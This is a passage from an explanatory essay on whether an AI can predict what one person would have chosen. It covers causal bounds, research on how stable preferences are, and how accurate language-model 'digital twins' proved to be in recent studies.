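In both columns, 60 per cent join with letter A and 40 per cent with letter B. The experiment therefore cannot tell them apart, and it would do no better with a million workers. The share who would join only with letter A lies anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If P_A and P_B are the shares who join with each letter, and S is the share who would join only with letter A, then

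max(0, P_A − P_B) ≤ S ≤ min(P_A, 1 − P_B)

Fred joined after reading letter A, so he belongs to the 60 per cent who would join with that letter. If we know nothing else about him, the chance that he would have refused with letter B is S divided by 0.6, which is between one third and 1. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these ranges without other kinds of data or stronger assumptions. The answer is not identifiable from this experiment, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not single it out.

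### What narrows the range

The simplest extra assumption is monotonicity, which here means nobody would join with letter B but refuse with letter A. The share who would join only with letter A is then exactly 20 per cent, and Fred's chance of refusing with letter B is one third. Monotonicity is fairly safe for prices, since few people would buy something at ten dollars and refuse it at eight. It is riskier for descriptions, because some workers may distrust a letter that makes a deduction sound like a benefit.

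*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) also considers an independence assumption, and says that both assumptions may fail in practice. If each worker's responses to the two letters were independent, 36 per cent would join only with letter A, and Fred's chance of refusing with letter B would be 60 per cent. But then workers who would join with letter A would be no more likely than others to join with letter B, which is hard to believe, because people who like the plan will tend to like it in either description. If we assume only that joining with one letter does not make joining with the other less likely, Fred's chance of refusing with letter B lies between one third and 60 per cent.

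Knowing more about the workers can narrow the range without any assumption about how their two responses are related. Suppose half of them are young, and 40 per cent of these join with letter A and 10 per cent with letter B. Among the older half, the figures are 80 and 70 per cent. The averages are still 60 and 40, but there is now at least a 75 per cent chance that a young worker who joined with letter A would have refused with letter B. For an older worker who joined with letter A, the chance is between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent. Across the whole workforce, the range for the share who would join only with letter A narrows to between 20 and 35 per cent. The gain can be smaller in real data. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a study of 192 breast-cancer patients in which grouping similar patients lowered the top of the range from 23.7 to 16.8 per cent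 and left the bottom at zero.

Records of ordinary behaviour can also help. Suppose that before the experiment, workers chose for themselves which letter to open:

- 45 per cent opened A and joined.
- 5 per cent opened A and did not join.
- 5 per cent opened B and joined.
- 45 per cent opened B and did not join.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains a formula that, applied to these records alone, puts the share of workers who would join only with letter A between 0 and 90 per cent. Combining the records with the experiment gives a much lower upper limit. Anyone who would join only with letter B must have either opened A and not joined or opened B and joined. Only 10 per cent of workers did either, so at most 10 per cent would join only with letter B. The experiment shows that the share who would join only with letter A is 20 points higher than the share who would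 join only with B, so it can't be above 30 per cent.

An experimenter can go further by recording a person's natural choice and then overriding it. For example, the company could ask each worker which letter they would rather open, then hand them one at random. This would show directly how often workers who would have opened letter A join after reading letter B. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) show that such experiments can measure some third-level quantities, contrary to a common belief that experiments can measure none of them. But even these experiments never show one worker's response to both letters. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that such data can narrow the ranges of the quantities these experiments cannot measure, but cannot give their exact values without further assumptions.

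### Predictions made before the draw

Randomisation also allows a fairly direct test of an AI's claims about individuals. Suppose the AI predicts what each worker would do with letter A and with letter B, and the company records both predictions before drawing lots. Each worker's response then tests one of the two predictions. The workers who get letter B are a random sample of everyone, so if the AI is right about 95 per cent of them, it is also right, within sampling error, about what 95 per cent of the others would have done with letter B. If it does equally well with letter A, both predictions are right for at least 90 per cent of workers, because only 5 per cent of the predictions for each letter are wrong.

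This is consistent with the bounds, because an AI that predicts so well has information that sorts workers into groups in which nearly everybody responds alike. But the guarantee weakens quickly as accuracy falls. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time with each letter, it might have both answers right for only half the workers. The test also measures only how often the AI is right, so it can't show whether the AI is right about Fred.

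This kind of test also requires that somebody be able to bring about the hypothetical circumstances. A company can send a different letter, and a doctor can correct a patient's false belief, so the test can cover ordinary changes of circumstance and many cases in which a person has more accurate information. It can't cover fifty years of moral growth, because nobody can give that to a randomly chosen half of the workers.

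### Asking the same person twice

Showing Fred both letters would work only if he responds the same way whenever he reads a given letter, and if reading the first letter does not affect his response to the second. Holland calls these assumptions temporal stability and causal transience. They are plausible for a light switch but doubtful for Fred, who may remember his first answer and repeat it to be consistent, or notice that the two letters describe the same plan.

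In a crossover design, half the workers read letter A first and half read letter B first. Comparing the two orders can show whether the first letter affects the second response on average, but not whether it affected Fred. A worker's two responses can also differ by chance. Suppose every worker has a 60 per cent chance of joining each time they read letter A and a 40 per cent chance each time they read letter B. In a crossover, 36 per cent would join with A and refuse with B. This would not show that the wording had decided their choice, because if the company sent letter A twice, 24 per cent would still join the first time and refuse the second. A crossover study therefore needs to repeat the same letter as well as switch letters.

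Repeated trials work best for small, frequent choices. If a café picked one of two menus at random every morning for several months, it could estimate how often Fred orders coffee with each, which is the sort of probability an AI can reasonably report. His choice of career could not be tested this way because he makes it too rarely.

### Withheld questions

Researchers can also hide answers a person has already given and see whether a model predicts them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys and economic games. A language model then received material about one person at a time and predicted that person's answers to questions not included in it. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview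 or with one another. Even so, the answers to about one in ten scored questions can be found in the interviews, and there is some basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten.

The main advantage of this method is that each person has a right answer, which also makes lucky guessing easy to detect. On 150 questions from a long-running American social survey, random guessing is right 35 per cent of the time, and always giving the most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time. A model therefore has to score above 59.3 per cent before its accuracy is evidence that it can tell individuals apart.

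But the answers hidden from the model are ones that people gave in their actual circumstances. If a model correctly predicts Fred's answer to a survey question, it has predicted what he thinks now, or what he would say if asked. Like a record of his purchases, this is weaker evidence about what he would say in very different circumstances, such as after losing his job. Similarly, researchers who study decisions for incapacitated patients can usually check predictions only against people who are still able to answer.

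### Asking people what they would do

The easiest substitute is to describe the circumstances to Fred and ask him what he would choose. People know a lot about themselves that no record contains, but they can be badly wrong about what they would do.

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran experiments in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another man what they believed were electric shocks, rising to 450 volts. When Milgram described this situation to 110 other people and asked how far they would go, none expected to go beyond 300 volts. In the first version of the experiment, 26 of the 40 volunteers went to 450.

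*Mispredicting affective and behavioral responses to racism* (2009), by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues, compared forecasts with behaviour more directly. According to the science writer Ed Yong's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (2009), the study had 120 volunteers, none of them black. Half sat in a room with a white actor and a black actor. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racist slur. Afterwards, each volunteer chose one of the actors as a partner for a word task. The other half only heard about the situation and said how they would react.

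Between 10 and 20 per cent of the forecasters said they would choose the white partner, but 63 per cent of the people in the room did. The forecasters also expected the racist comments to upset them a great deal, yet people who heard the comments were no more distressed than people who heard nothing. Forecasts were no more accurate when another group watched a video filmed from the volunteer's point of view. In that group, 17 per cent said they would choose the white partner, while 73 per cent of those who lived through the scene did. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists* gives the last figure as 71 per cent.

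No volunteer both forecast a choice and lived through the scene, so the study does not show that any particular forecast was wrong. But if the groups were alike, the same arithmetic as for the two letters implies that at least 56 per cent of people (73 minus 17) would forecast one partner and choose the other.

The forecasters may have been trying to look good. Yong replies that the people in the room had the same reason to try. His reply is not quite conclusive, because a description of the incident makes racism the obvious subject of the question, whereas the people in the room were choosing a partner for a word task. The British Psychological Society suggests another explanation, that people forecast from their conscious attitudes but act partly on attitudes they are unaware of. On either explanation, an AI that relied on people's forecasts to know what they would choose would often be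 wrong.

The AI may still have reason to use the forecasts. Someone who says they would refuse to work with a racist may be wrong about what they would do but sincere about the kind of person they want to be. Under Yudkowsky's condition that we "were more the people we wished we were", the forecast would be evidence about the person's extrapolated volition, even though it is poor evidence of their behaviour. Both studies concern tense moral situations, where people have strong reasons to think well of themselves, so Fred's forecast of what he would order at a new café may be much more accurate.

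### Comparing a model with people's own consistency

If people don't always give the same answer twice, a model can't be expected to predict every answer. Park and colleagues therefore asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later. The participants gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time, a rate called test-retest agreement. Researchers sometimes divide a model's accuracy by this rate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85 per cent accuracy first reported for these simulations was such a ratio, not the percentage of answers that the model predicted correctly.

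The ratio makes weak predictors look better than they are. Always giving the most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time, but dividing by 79.5 per cent raises that score to 75 per cent. The best simulation with no training on other participants' answers was right 72.8 per cent of the time, which the same division raises to 92 per cent.

A deeper flaw is that test-retest agreement is not the highest accuracy a model can reach. Suppose that whenever someone asks Fred a certain question, he has an 80 per cent chance of saying yes, whatever he said before. He gives the same answer twice if he says yes both times or no both times, and the chance of that is

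0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Fred agrees with himself on a retest 68 per cent of the time. A model that always guesses yes is right 80 per cent of the time, so its ratio is 118 per cent. The ratio is above 100 per cent because Fred's inconsistency affects both answers in a retest but only one when the model's guess is steady, not because the model knows Fred better than he knows himself.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they score models of brain activity. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) defines the true ceiling by comparing the recorded response with a noise-free response, rather than with a second noisy recording. If two equally noisy recordings have a correlation of 0.64, the ceiling is the square root of that correlation, 0.8.

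For survey answers, the ceiling on accuracy depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across questions. Suppose all the questions were yes-or-no and people's two answers to each were independent, apart from their fixed tendencies. If people were perfectly consistent on some questions and answered the rest at random, the ceiling would equal the retest figure of 79.5 per cent. If they were equally inconsistent on every question, the ceiling would be about 88 per cent, and the same simulation would have reached 82 per cent of the possible accuracy instead of 92. People may also remember their first answers and repeat them, which would make them seem more consistent than they are.

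It is better to report the raw accuracy, the retest figure and the score for the most common answer together, as Park and colleagues do. For 200 participants, they also had the model give a probability for each possible answer and graded it with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this can be the average squared gap between the stated probability of yes and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If Fred says yes 80 per cent of the time, a model that always gives yes a probability of 80 per cent will average 0.16, while one that always gives it 100 per cent will average 0.20. Both would predict yes every time and be equally accurate, but the first gets a better Brier score because its probability matches how often Fred says yes.

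## How stable are people's choices?

Fred, who says yes 80 per cent of the time, is a made-up example. How often real people repeat a choice depends a great deal on how close the options are in value to them, and sometimes on how the question is asked. Predicting choices requires knowing why answers change as well as how often, because a predictor can learn some of the causes.

Suppose a café's records show that Fred orders coffee on half his visits and tea on the other half. He may be choosing at random, or he may come equally often in the morning and afternoon, and order coffee on 90 per cent of his morning visits and 10 per cent of his afternoon visits. In the second case, a predictor that always gives coffee a 50 per cent chance will have an average Brier score of 0.25, while one that uses the time of day to give coffee a 90 or 10 per cent chance will average 0.09. The improvement of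 0.16 comes from a systematic dependence on circumstances, which a model can learn. The remaining 0.09 is noise to a predictor that uses only the time of day, but if Fred's choice also depends on the weather, a predictor that uses both could do better still.

### The same question again

Economists often study repeated choices with gambles, because they can describe a gamble exactly, offer it again and pay out real money. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people 100 questions about gambles on two occasions. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, put the share of choices that people reverse in such research at 20 to 30 per cent, and close to 50 per cent for some tasks.

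Their own data come from 142 people in Berlin who faced the same 91 pairs of gambles twice, about two weeks apart. The average person reversed 29 per cent of their choices. But in 87 of the 91 pairs, the more popular gamble was the same both times, so the group was far more predictable than its members. If each person's two answers were independent apart from their fixed tendencies, the arithmetic used above for survey answers implies that even a perfect predictor of individual choices would have been right only 71 to 82 per cent of the time.

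Kovalenko and colleagues also worked out how much switching to expect if everybody were alike. If each person picks gamble A with probability p on each occasion, the chance that they switch is

2p(1 − p)

The formula therefore predicts that half the people will switch when a pair of gambles splits the group evenly, whereas nobody would switch if half always took A and the other half always took B. The observed rates were mostly lower than the formula predicts, especially for evenly split pairs. So these people chose partly at random, but they also differed from one another in lasting ways that a predictor of individuals can learn.

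Some of the apparent randomness could come from the experiment itself, since most researchers shuffle the questions and people may judge a gamble by comparison with the previous one. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested this by giving 155 people the same gambles four times in one session, twice in one order and twice in another. People made the same choice in 80.7 per cent of comparisons, and keeping the order the same made no difference. This rules out question order as the cause of the inconsistency, but not other hidden circumstances such as wandering attention. People were more consistent when the two gambles' average payouts differed more.

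Consistency also depends on whether people know the odds. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a study by Duersch and colleagues in which 85 per cent of participants had the same attitude to risk two months later, but only 57 per cent had the same attitude to ambiguity, meaning gambles with unknown odds.

### Changing an answer on purpose

People might also vary their answers because they want to. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students ten choices between gambles, three times each, with other questions in between. Ninety per cent changed at least one answer. When the researchers later asked seven of the questions three times in a row, and told the students they were doing so, 71 per cent still changed at least one answer.

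Nearly all the changes were on hard questions. One of these was a choice between a gamble that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and a gamble that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. On each hard question, between 39 and 51 per cent of the students changed their answer when the repetitions were far apart. Hardly anyone did so on easy questions, such as whether to take 85 tokens for certain or a gamble that would probably pay 16 or less.

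Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the inconsistency in their data was deliberate. Of the students who varied their answers when asked the same question several times in a row, 79 per cent said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge. 29 per cent also paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide. A passing mood or a misreading is unlikely to explain differences between three decisions made within a minute or so.

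Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues dispute this in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025). They point out that the hard questions were all close calls and the easy ones were not close, so the original experiment could not separate difficulty from closeness. They ran new experiments with 37 pairs of gambles, 30 of which fell between these extremes, and found that people became less consistent as the two gambles came closer in value to them. They also let participants explicitly choose a random mix of the two gambles, but how often people chose the mix did not match how much their answers varied when they faced the same question again. In another experiment, participants chose to pay for a coin flip only 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 of the 221 never did.

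The mismatch is good evidence that most ordinary inconsistency is not deliberate randomisation, although some people clearly like to leave a choice to chance. Researchers still disagree about this. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original pattern and linked it to conflicts between striking features of the gambles, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, rather than to difficulty.

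A predictor can learn how often a person makes each choice without settling whether the variation is noise, but an assistant that acts on those frequencies can't ignore the question. If Fred orders coffee 60 per cent of the time and tea 40 per cent, the most accurate prediction is coffee every time. An assistant that therefore brings him coffee every day will do little harm if the variation is noise, but will serve him badly if he varies his order because he likes variety.

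### Is there a stable taste for risk?

Choices would be easier to predict if they came from a few lasting traits. Someone who knew how much risk Fred tolerates could then work out what he would do in circumstances he had never faced. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 358 measures of risk preference, using long-running studies with a total of 579,114 respondents.

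There were three kinds of measures. In the first, people said how willing they were to take risks. In the second, they reported how often they did risky things such as drinking or smoking. In the third, they chose between gambles or played similar games. The researchers estimated the reliability of each kind, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. It was 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for reported habits and only 0.25 for choice tasks. Among the habits, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

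Reliability can be low even when each person chooses quite consistently. If everyone had nearly the same tolerance for risk, small errors would be enough to change their ranking. But predicting individuals' choices depends on lasting differences between people, so the low reliability of choice tasks is a problem whether people are erratic or just similar to one another.

The measures were also only weakly correlated. The average correlation between two of them was 0.17, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or lower. Unreliable measurement explained very little of the variation in these correlations. Knowing how Fred chooses between gambles would therefore be almost no help in predicting how he drives. An AI could predict well that a smoker will still be smoking next year, but probably from the record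 of smoking rather than from a general "taste for risk".

### Choosing and pricing

In the studies so far, people changed their answers even when the question stayed the same. They also change their answers when asked about the same preference in a different way, and these changes often go in a consistent direction.

*Evaluation Scale or Output Format* gives a typical pair of bets. One offers a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10, and the other a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. Most people choose the first but, when asked to price the bets, put a higher price on the second. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this pattern, called preference reversal, in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. According to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, the rate of reversals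 can exceed 50 per cent for pairs of bets designed to produce them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, explain these reversals by how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the bet's other features, but not far enough. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from careless experiments, but the reversals persisted when they used real money and several other controls.

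If an AI knows whether Fred will be choosing between the bets or naming a price for each, it can predict a reversal as easily as any other regular behaviour. It would be much harder to say which bet he prefers. That requires inferring what he wants from what he chooses, and more data on both kinds of answer would not settle the question.

### Arbitrary anchors

What people will pay for a product can also depend on a number that has nothing to do with it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then gave the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

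Later results have been mixed. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects with ordinary goods and gambles. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and also found a smaller effect. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis and colleagues found no effect in a large sample when the anchor was obviously random. A predictor should not assume that any number Fred happens to see will triple what he is willing to pay.

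However large the effect was, nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, whichever digits they had. An AI could therefore correctly predict which of the two products such a student would prefer and still be badly wrong about how much they would pay for it.

### How much do nudges change?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options and their costs more or less the same. For example, an employer might enrol everyone in the pension plan unless they opt out. If nudges usually work well, many everyday choices depend on details that a record of the choice leaves out.

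Researchers disagree about the average effect of nudges. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found a small to medium effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They also saw signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data the same year in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Corrected for this bias, their estimate was 0.04, and the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 0.14.

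Better evidence comes from trials that were reported whether or not they worked. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 trials by two American "nudge units", which test such changes for governments. The average nudge raised the share of people doing what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. This suggests the typical nudge has a real but small effect.

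The average effect of hundreds of different nudges is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them, and Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely. Nudges could also affect many people and still have a small average effect, because opposite effects can cancel out, as with the two pension letters.

### Who should get the kidney?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of whether people give the same answer when a moral question is repeated. People recruited online chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three easy and three controversial, appeared in every session. The researchers analysed 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

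In the second study, people chose their usual patient at least 99 per cent of the time in each easy pair and 86 to 88 per cent of the time in the controversial ones. These figures are not directly comparable with the 71 per cent agreement for gambles, which measures how often two answers match. Someone who picks their usual patient 86 per cent of the time will give the same answer on two given occasions only about 76 per cent of the time.

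In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years for a kidney and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependants. They also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. The group split almost evenly, with 53 per cent of choices for A, but on average each person made their own more frequent choice 86 per cent of the time. If everyone had been tossing a coin, that figure would have been about 60 per cent, because 20 tosses of a fair coin usually produce slightly more of one side than the other. So most of the disagreement was between people with fairly settled views, and an AI with information about each person could predict their choices much better than one with information only about the group.

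Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency that remained, because people took longer over their unusual answers. For the pair just described, they took 13.7 seconds when they gave their unusual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. People's choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were close.

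The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. This gap understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with each other. Part of the disagreement comes from the fitting, because even models fitted to an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed only 89 per cent of the time. The models of different people were also fitted to all of each person's sessions instead of one, which should have made them less noisy.

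None of these participants had anything at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or less.

### Preferences about dying

Seriously ill patients have something at stake when they make choices about their care. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies in which researchers asked 5,711 such patients about their care at least twice. The questions covered life-sustaining treatment, where patients wanted to die, and whether they cared more about living longer or about comfort. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their minds at some point.

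An earlier review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), was more reassuring. It found that in most studies more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. Preferences for refusing treatment were more stable than preferences for receiving it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) also cites a figure of 70 per cent, as a reason why a patient's written instructions may not settle what they would want now.

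Murali and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how many times researchers asked patients. Earlier reviews relied on studies that asked twice within a short period. In the better studies in the new review, the share of patients who changed their answers was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

That pattern would appear even if nobody's underlying wishes had changed. The review counts a patient as unstable after a single change of answer, so asking more questions makes it more likely that random variation will put a patient in that group. Suppose every patient had an unchanging 85 per cent chance of giving their usual answer. About 26 per cent would appear to change if researchers asked twice, and 68 per cent would if they asked seven times. A count of patients who ever changed therefore cannot distinguish people who wavered once from people who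 came to want something else.

There is better evidence that some of the changes have causes. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Those who felt hopeless moved towards preferring quality of life over a longer life. In one trial, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. But none of the nine studies that examined age found that it predicted change.

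An AI that knew a patient's mood, recent history and understanding of the illness might therefore predict better than one that knew only an old form. But current evidence would be of limited use to it, because many of the studies report that a factor was associated with change but not in which direction. Two of them have conflicting findings on whether patients in poor health are more or less likely to change their minds.

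### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments on choice blindness show why we can't reliably check an AI's claim about Fred by asking him whether it is right.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to switch the photographs, so people received the face they had rejected. They noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, and sometimes mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

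Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a questionnaire that secretly reversed the meaning of some statements after people had rated them. When asked to explain their ratings, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

Some participants may have noticed the switch and kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. Most people would notice a switch in a choice as important as whom to marry, and most of the choices in these experiments mattered far less. But in a later experiment with faces, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a switched photograph tended to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the same pair again.

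If an AI tells Fred that he would have chosen the blue coat, and Fred agrees and gives excellent reasons, he may be agreeing because the AI told him so. He may then choose the blue coat next time, which would make the claim look like a successful prediction. A fair test has to record the AI's claim and keep it from Fred until he has chosen.

### Do people construct their preferences or discover them?

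Slovic and other psychologists concluded from findings like these that people often have no preference until somebody asks for one, and then construct it from whatever the question brings to mind. A request for a price makes them think of money, so they give the prize more weight.

Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals, proposed an alternative in 1996 called the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have settled preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. On this view, their first answers are impulsive, and later ones come closer to what they want. If Plott is right, experiments with inexperienced students mostly record impulsive first answers.

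Some evidence supports his view. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people who reversed their preferences, buying and selling bets so that those people lost money in each round. The reversals soon stopped. But it is unclear whether these people had discovered what they wanted, since they might only have learned to avoid being exploited.

Greater consistency is not enough to show that someone has discovered a preference. Participants in Spicer and colleagues' experiment became more consistent over the session, but their choices came no closer to the gambles with the higher average payout, or to those that would be best under a standard model of risk attitudes. Instead, they relied more on simple rules of thumb. Ariely's students also ranked products consistently, but around a price taken from their social security numbers. Agranov and Ortoleva add that if people were still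 discovering their preferences, they should have varied their answers less by the later part of the experiment, but 71 per cent still varied their answers then.

A better test would give similar people different kinds of experience and see whether they make the same choices. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer did something close to this in *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies—and Creates New Ones* (2009). Repeated trading removed the usual preference reversals, but when people saw how often the long shot lost, many began to reverse in the opposite direction. This suggests that, at least for unfamiliar gambles, people don't have a single settled preference that any sensible experience would reveal.

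Neither view seems right about everything. A smoker of thirty years presumably doesn't construct a preference for cigarettes whenever a researcher asks. People more plausibly construct preferences when they have little experience and no obvious standard, as when they put a price on hearing an unpleasant noise. A predictor can work with both kinds of preference, but for a constructed one, the hypothetical has to specify how someone asked the question. "What would Fred have paid?" has no single answer if he would have paid $20 after one question and $40 after another.

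### Which choices are stable enough to predict?

The stability of a choice seems to depend less on its subject than on how clearly the person favours one option. People were almost perfectly consistent about easy gambles and easy kidney cases, and wavered over hard ones of both kinds. Old habits such as smoking are also stable enough for good predictions about particular people. Close calls, the prices people put on unfamiliar things, and their wishes about care during a changing illness are not stable enough, unless the predictor knows a lot about the circumstances or gives only a probability.

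People seldom need help predicting the clear cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out a related problem in training a model on people's judgments. Close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line, but they also get the noisiest answers. Asking the same person several times helps, because the noise averages out and the model can learn how strongly the person leans toward one option.

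If Fred finds two options almost equally good, a wrong prediction about which he would choose may not matter much to him. But it may matter a great deal if the options are on a par rather than nearly equal, as with his choice of career. And if he is choosing which of two patients gets a kidney, a wrong prediction matters to the patient who goes without, even if Fred is indifferent.

Systematic changes are easier to deal with if the records include the circumstances that cause them. A model trained on thousands of choices but no prices would not learn that Fred values a long shot more highly when he is selling it. A model trained on both choices and prices can predict each, and it will often predict two answers where the questioner expected one. It might correctly predict that a patient would refuse a ventilator if a doctor asked today, while she is in pain and feels hopeless, but accept it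 if asked next week, once the pain was under control.

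## How well do AI models predict one person's choices?

People repeat enough of their choices that a predictor with plenty of information about Fred could get many of his right. Language models are obvious candidates because they can process whatever he has written or said about himself and answer questions nobody has asked him. A digital twin is a language model given extensive data about one person to answer as that person would. The start-up Simile raised $100 million from investors in February 2026 to predict human behaviour, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026).

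### How to build a digital twin

The usual method has four steps.

1. Researchers collect data about a person, most often through a long interview or survey.
2. They turn the data into text, such as a transcript, a list of questions and answers, or a summary.
3. They put this text into the model's context, meaning the material it processes before answering. They then add a new question and an instruction to answer as this person would.
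4. They ask the real person the same question and compare the two answers.

The same model can serve as Fred's twin in one conversation and his neighbour's in the next, because only the text it is given changes. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on people's recorded answers. Researchers usually fine-tune one model on thousands of people, and then still have to give it the data about Fred.

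Kinzinger and Hartmann tested several versions of this method with 500 people from a German household survey. Given all the available data, each of their three models was more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a written summary. Asking the models to reason before answering made them better at telling people apart, but not more accurate. More data helped, although the last quarter of the questions added little.

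### Early results

Park and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate 1,052 Americans who had been interviewed, and the results, first released in 2024, made digital twins look promising. Kinzinger and Hartmann report these results as ratios, dividing how well the model matched people's answers by how well people matched their own answers two weeks later. On the social survey, the ratio was 0.83 for a model given the interview and 0.74 for one given only demographic facts such as age and sex. In economic games, it was 0.66. Such ratios make weak predictors look better than they are, but the gap between 0.83 and 0.74 suggests that the interviews contained useful information that the demographic facts did not.

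In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions in four sessions. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to build a "digital twin" that simulated each participant, then tested the twins on answers they had withheld. The twins were about 72 per cent accurate, which is 88 per cent of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers when asked the same questions again.

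Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, questioned this result for two reasons. Toubia's team had not checked whether a few demographic facts would have predicted the answers just as well. Also, most of the withheld questions came from famous experiments, whose results the model could have learned from its training data.

### The Columbia mega-study

To settle these doubts, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, then answered the same questions.

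The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If Fred answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people with higher answers had twins with higher answers.

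| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means that predictions on a seven-point scale were off by about one and a half points on average. Giving the twins hundreds of answers about a person reduced the average error by less than a tenth of a point compared with giving them no personal data. The difference between these full twins and twins given only demographics was small enough to be due to chance.

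The full data raised the correlation only to about 0.20, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the differences between people. The model with no personal data scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

### Why accuracy can be high when correlation is low

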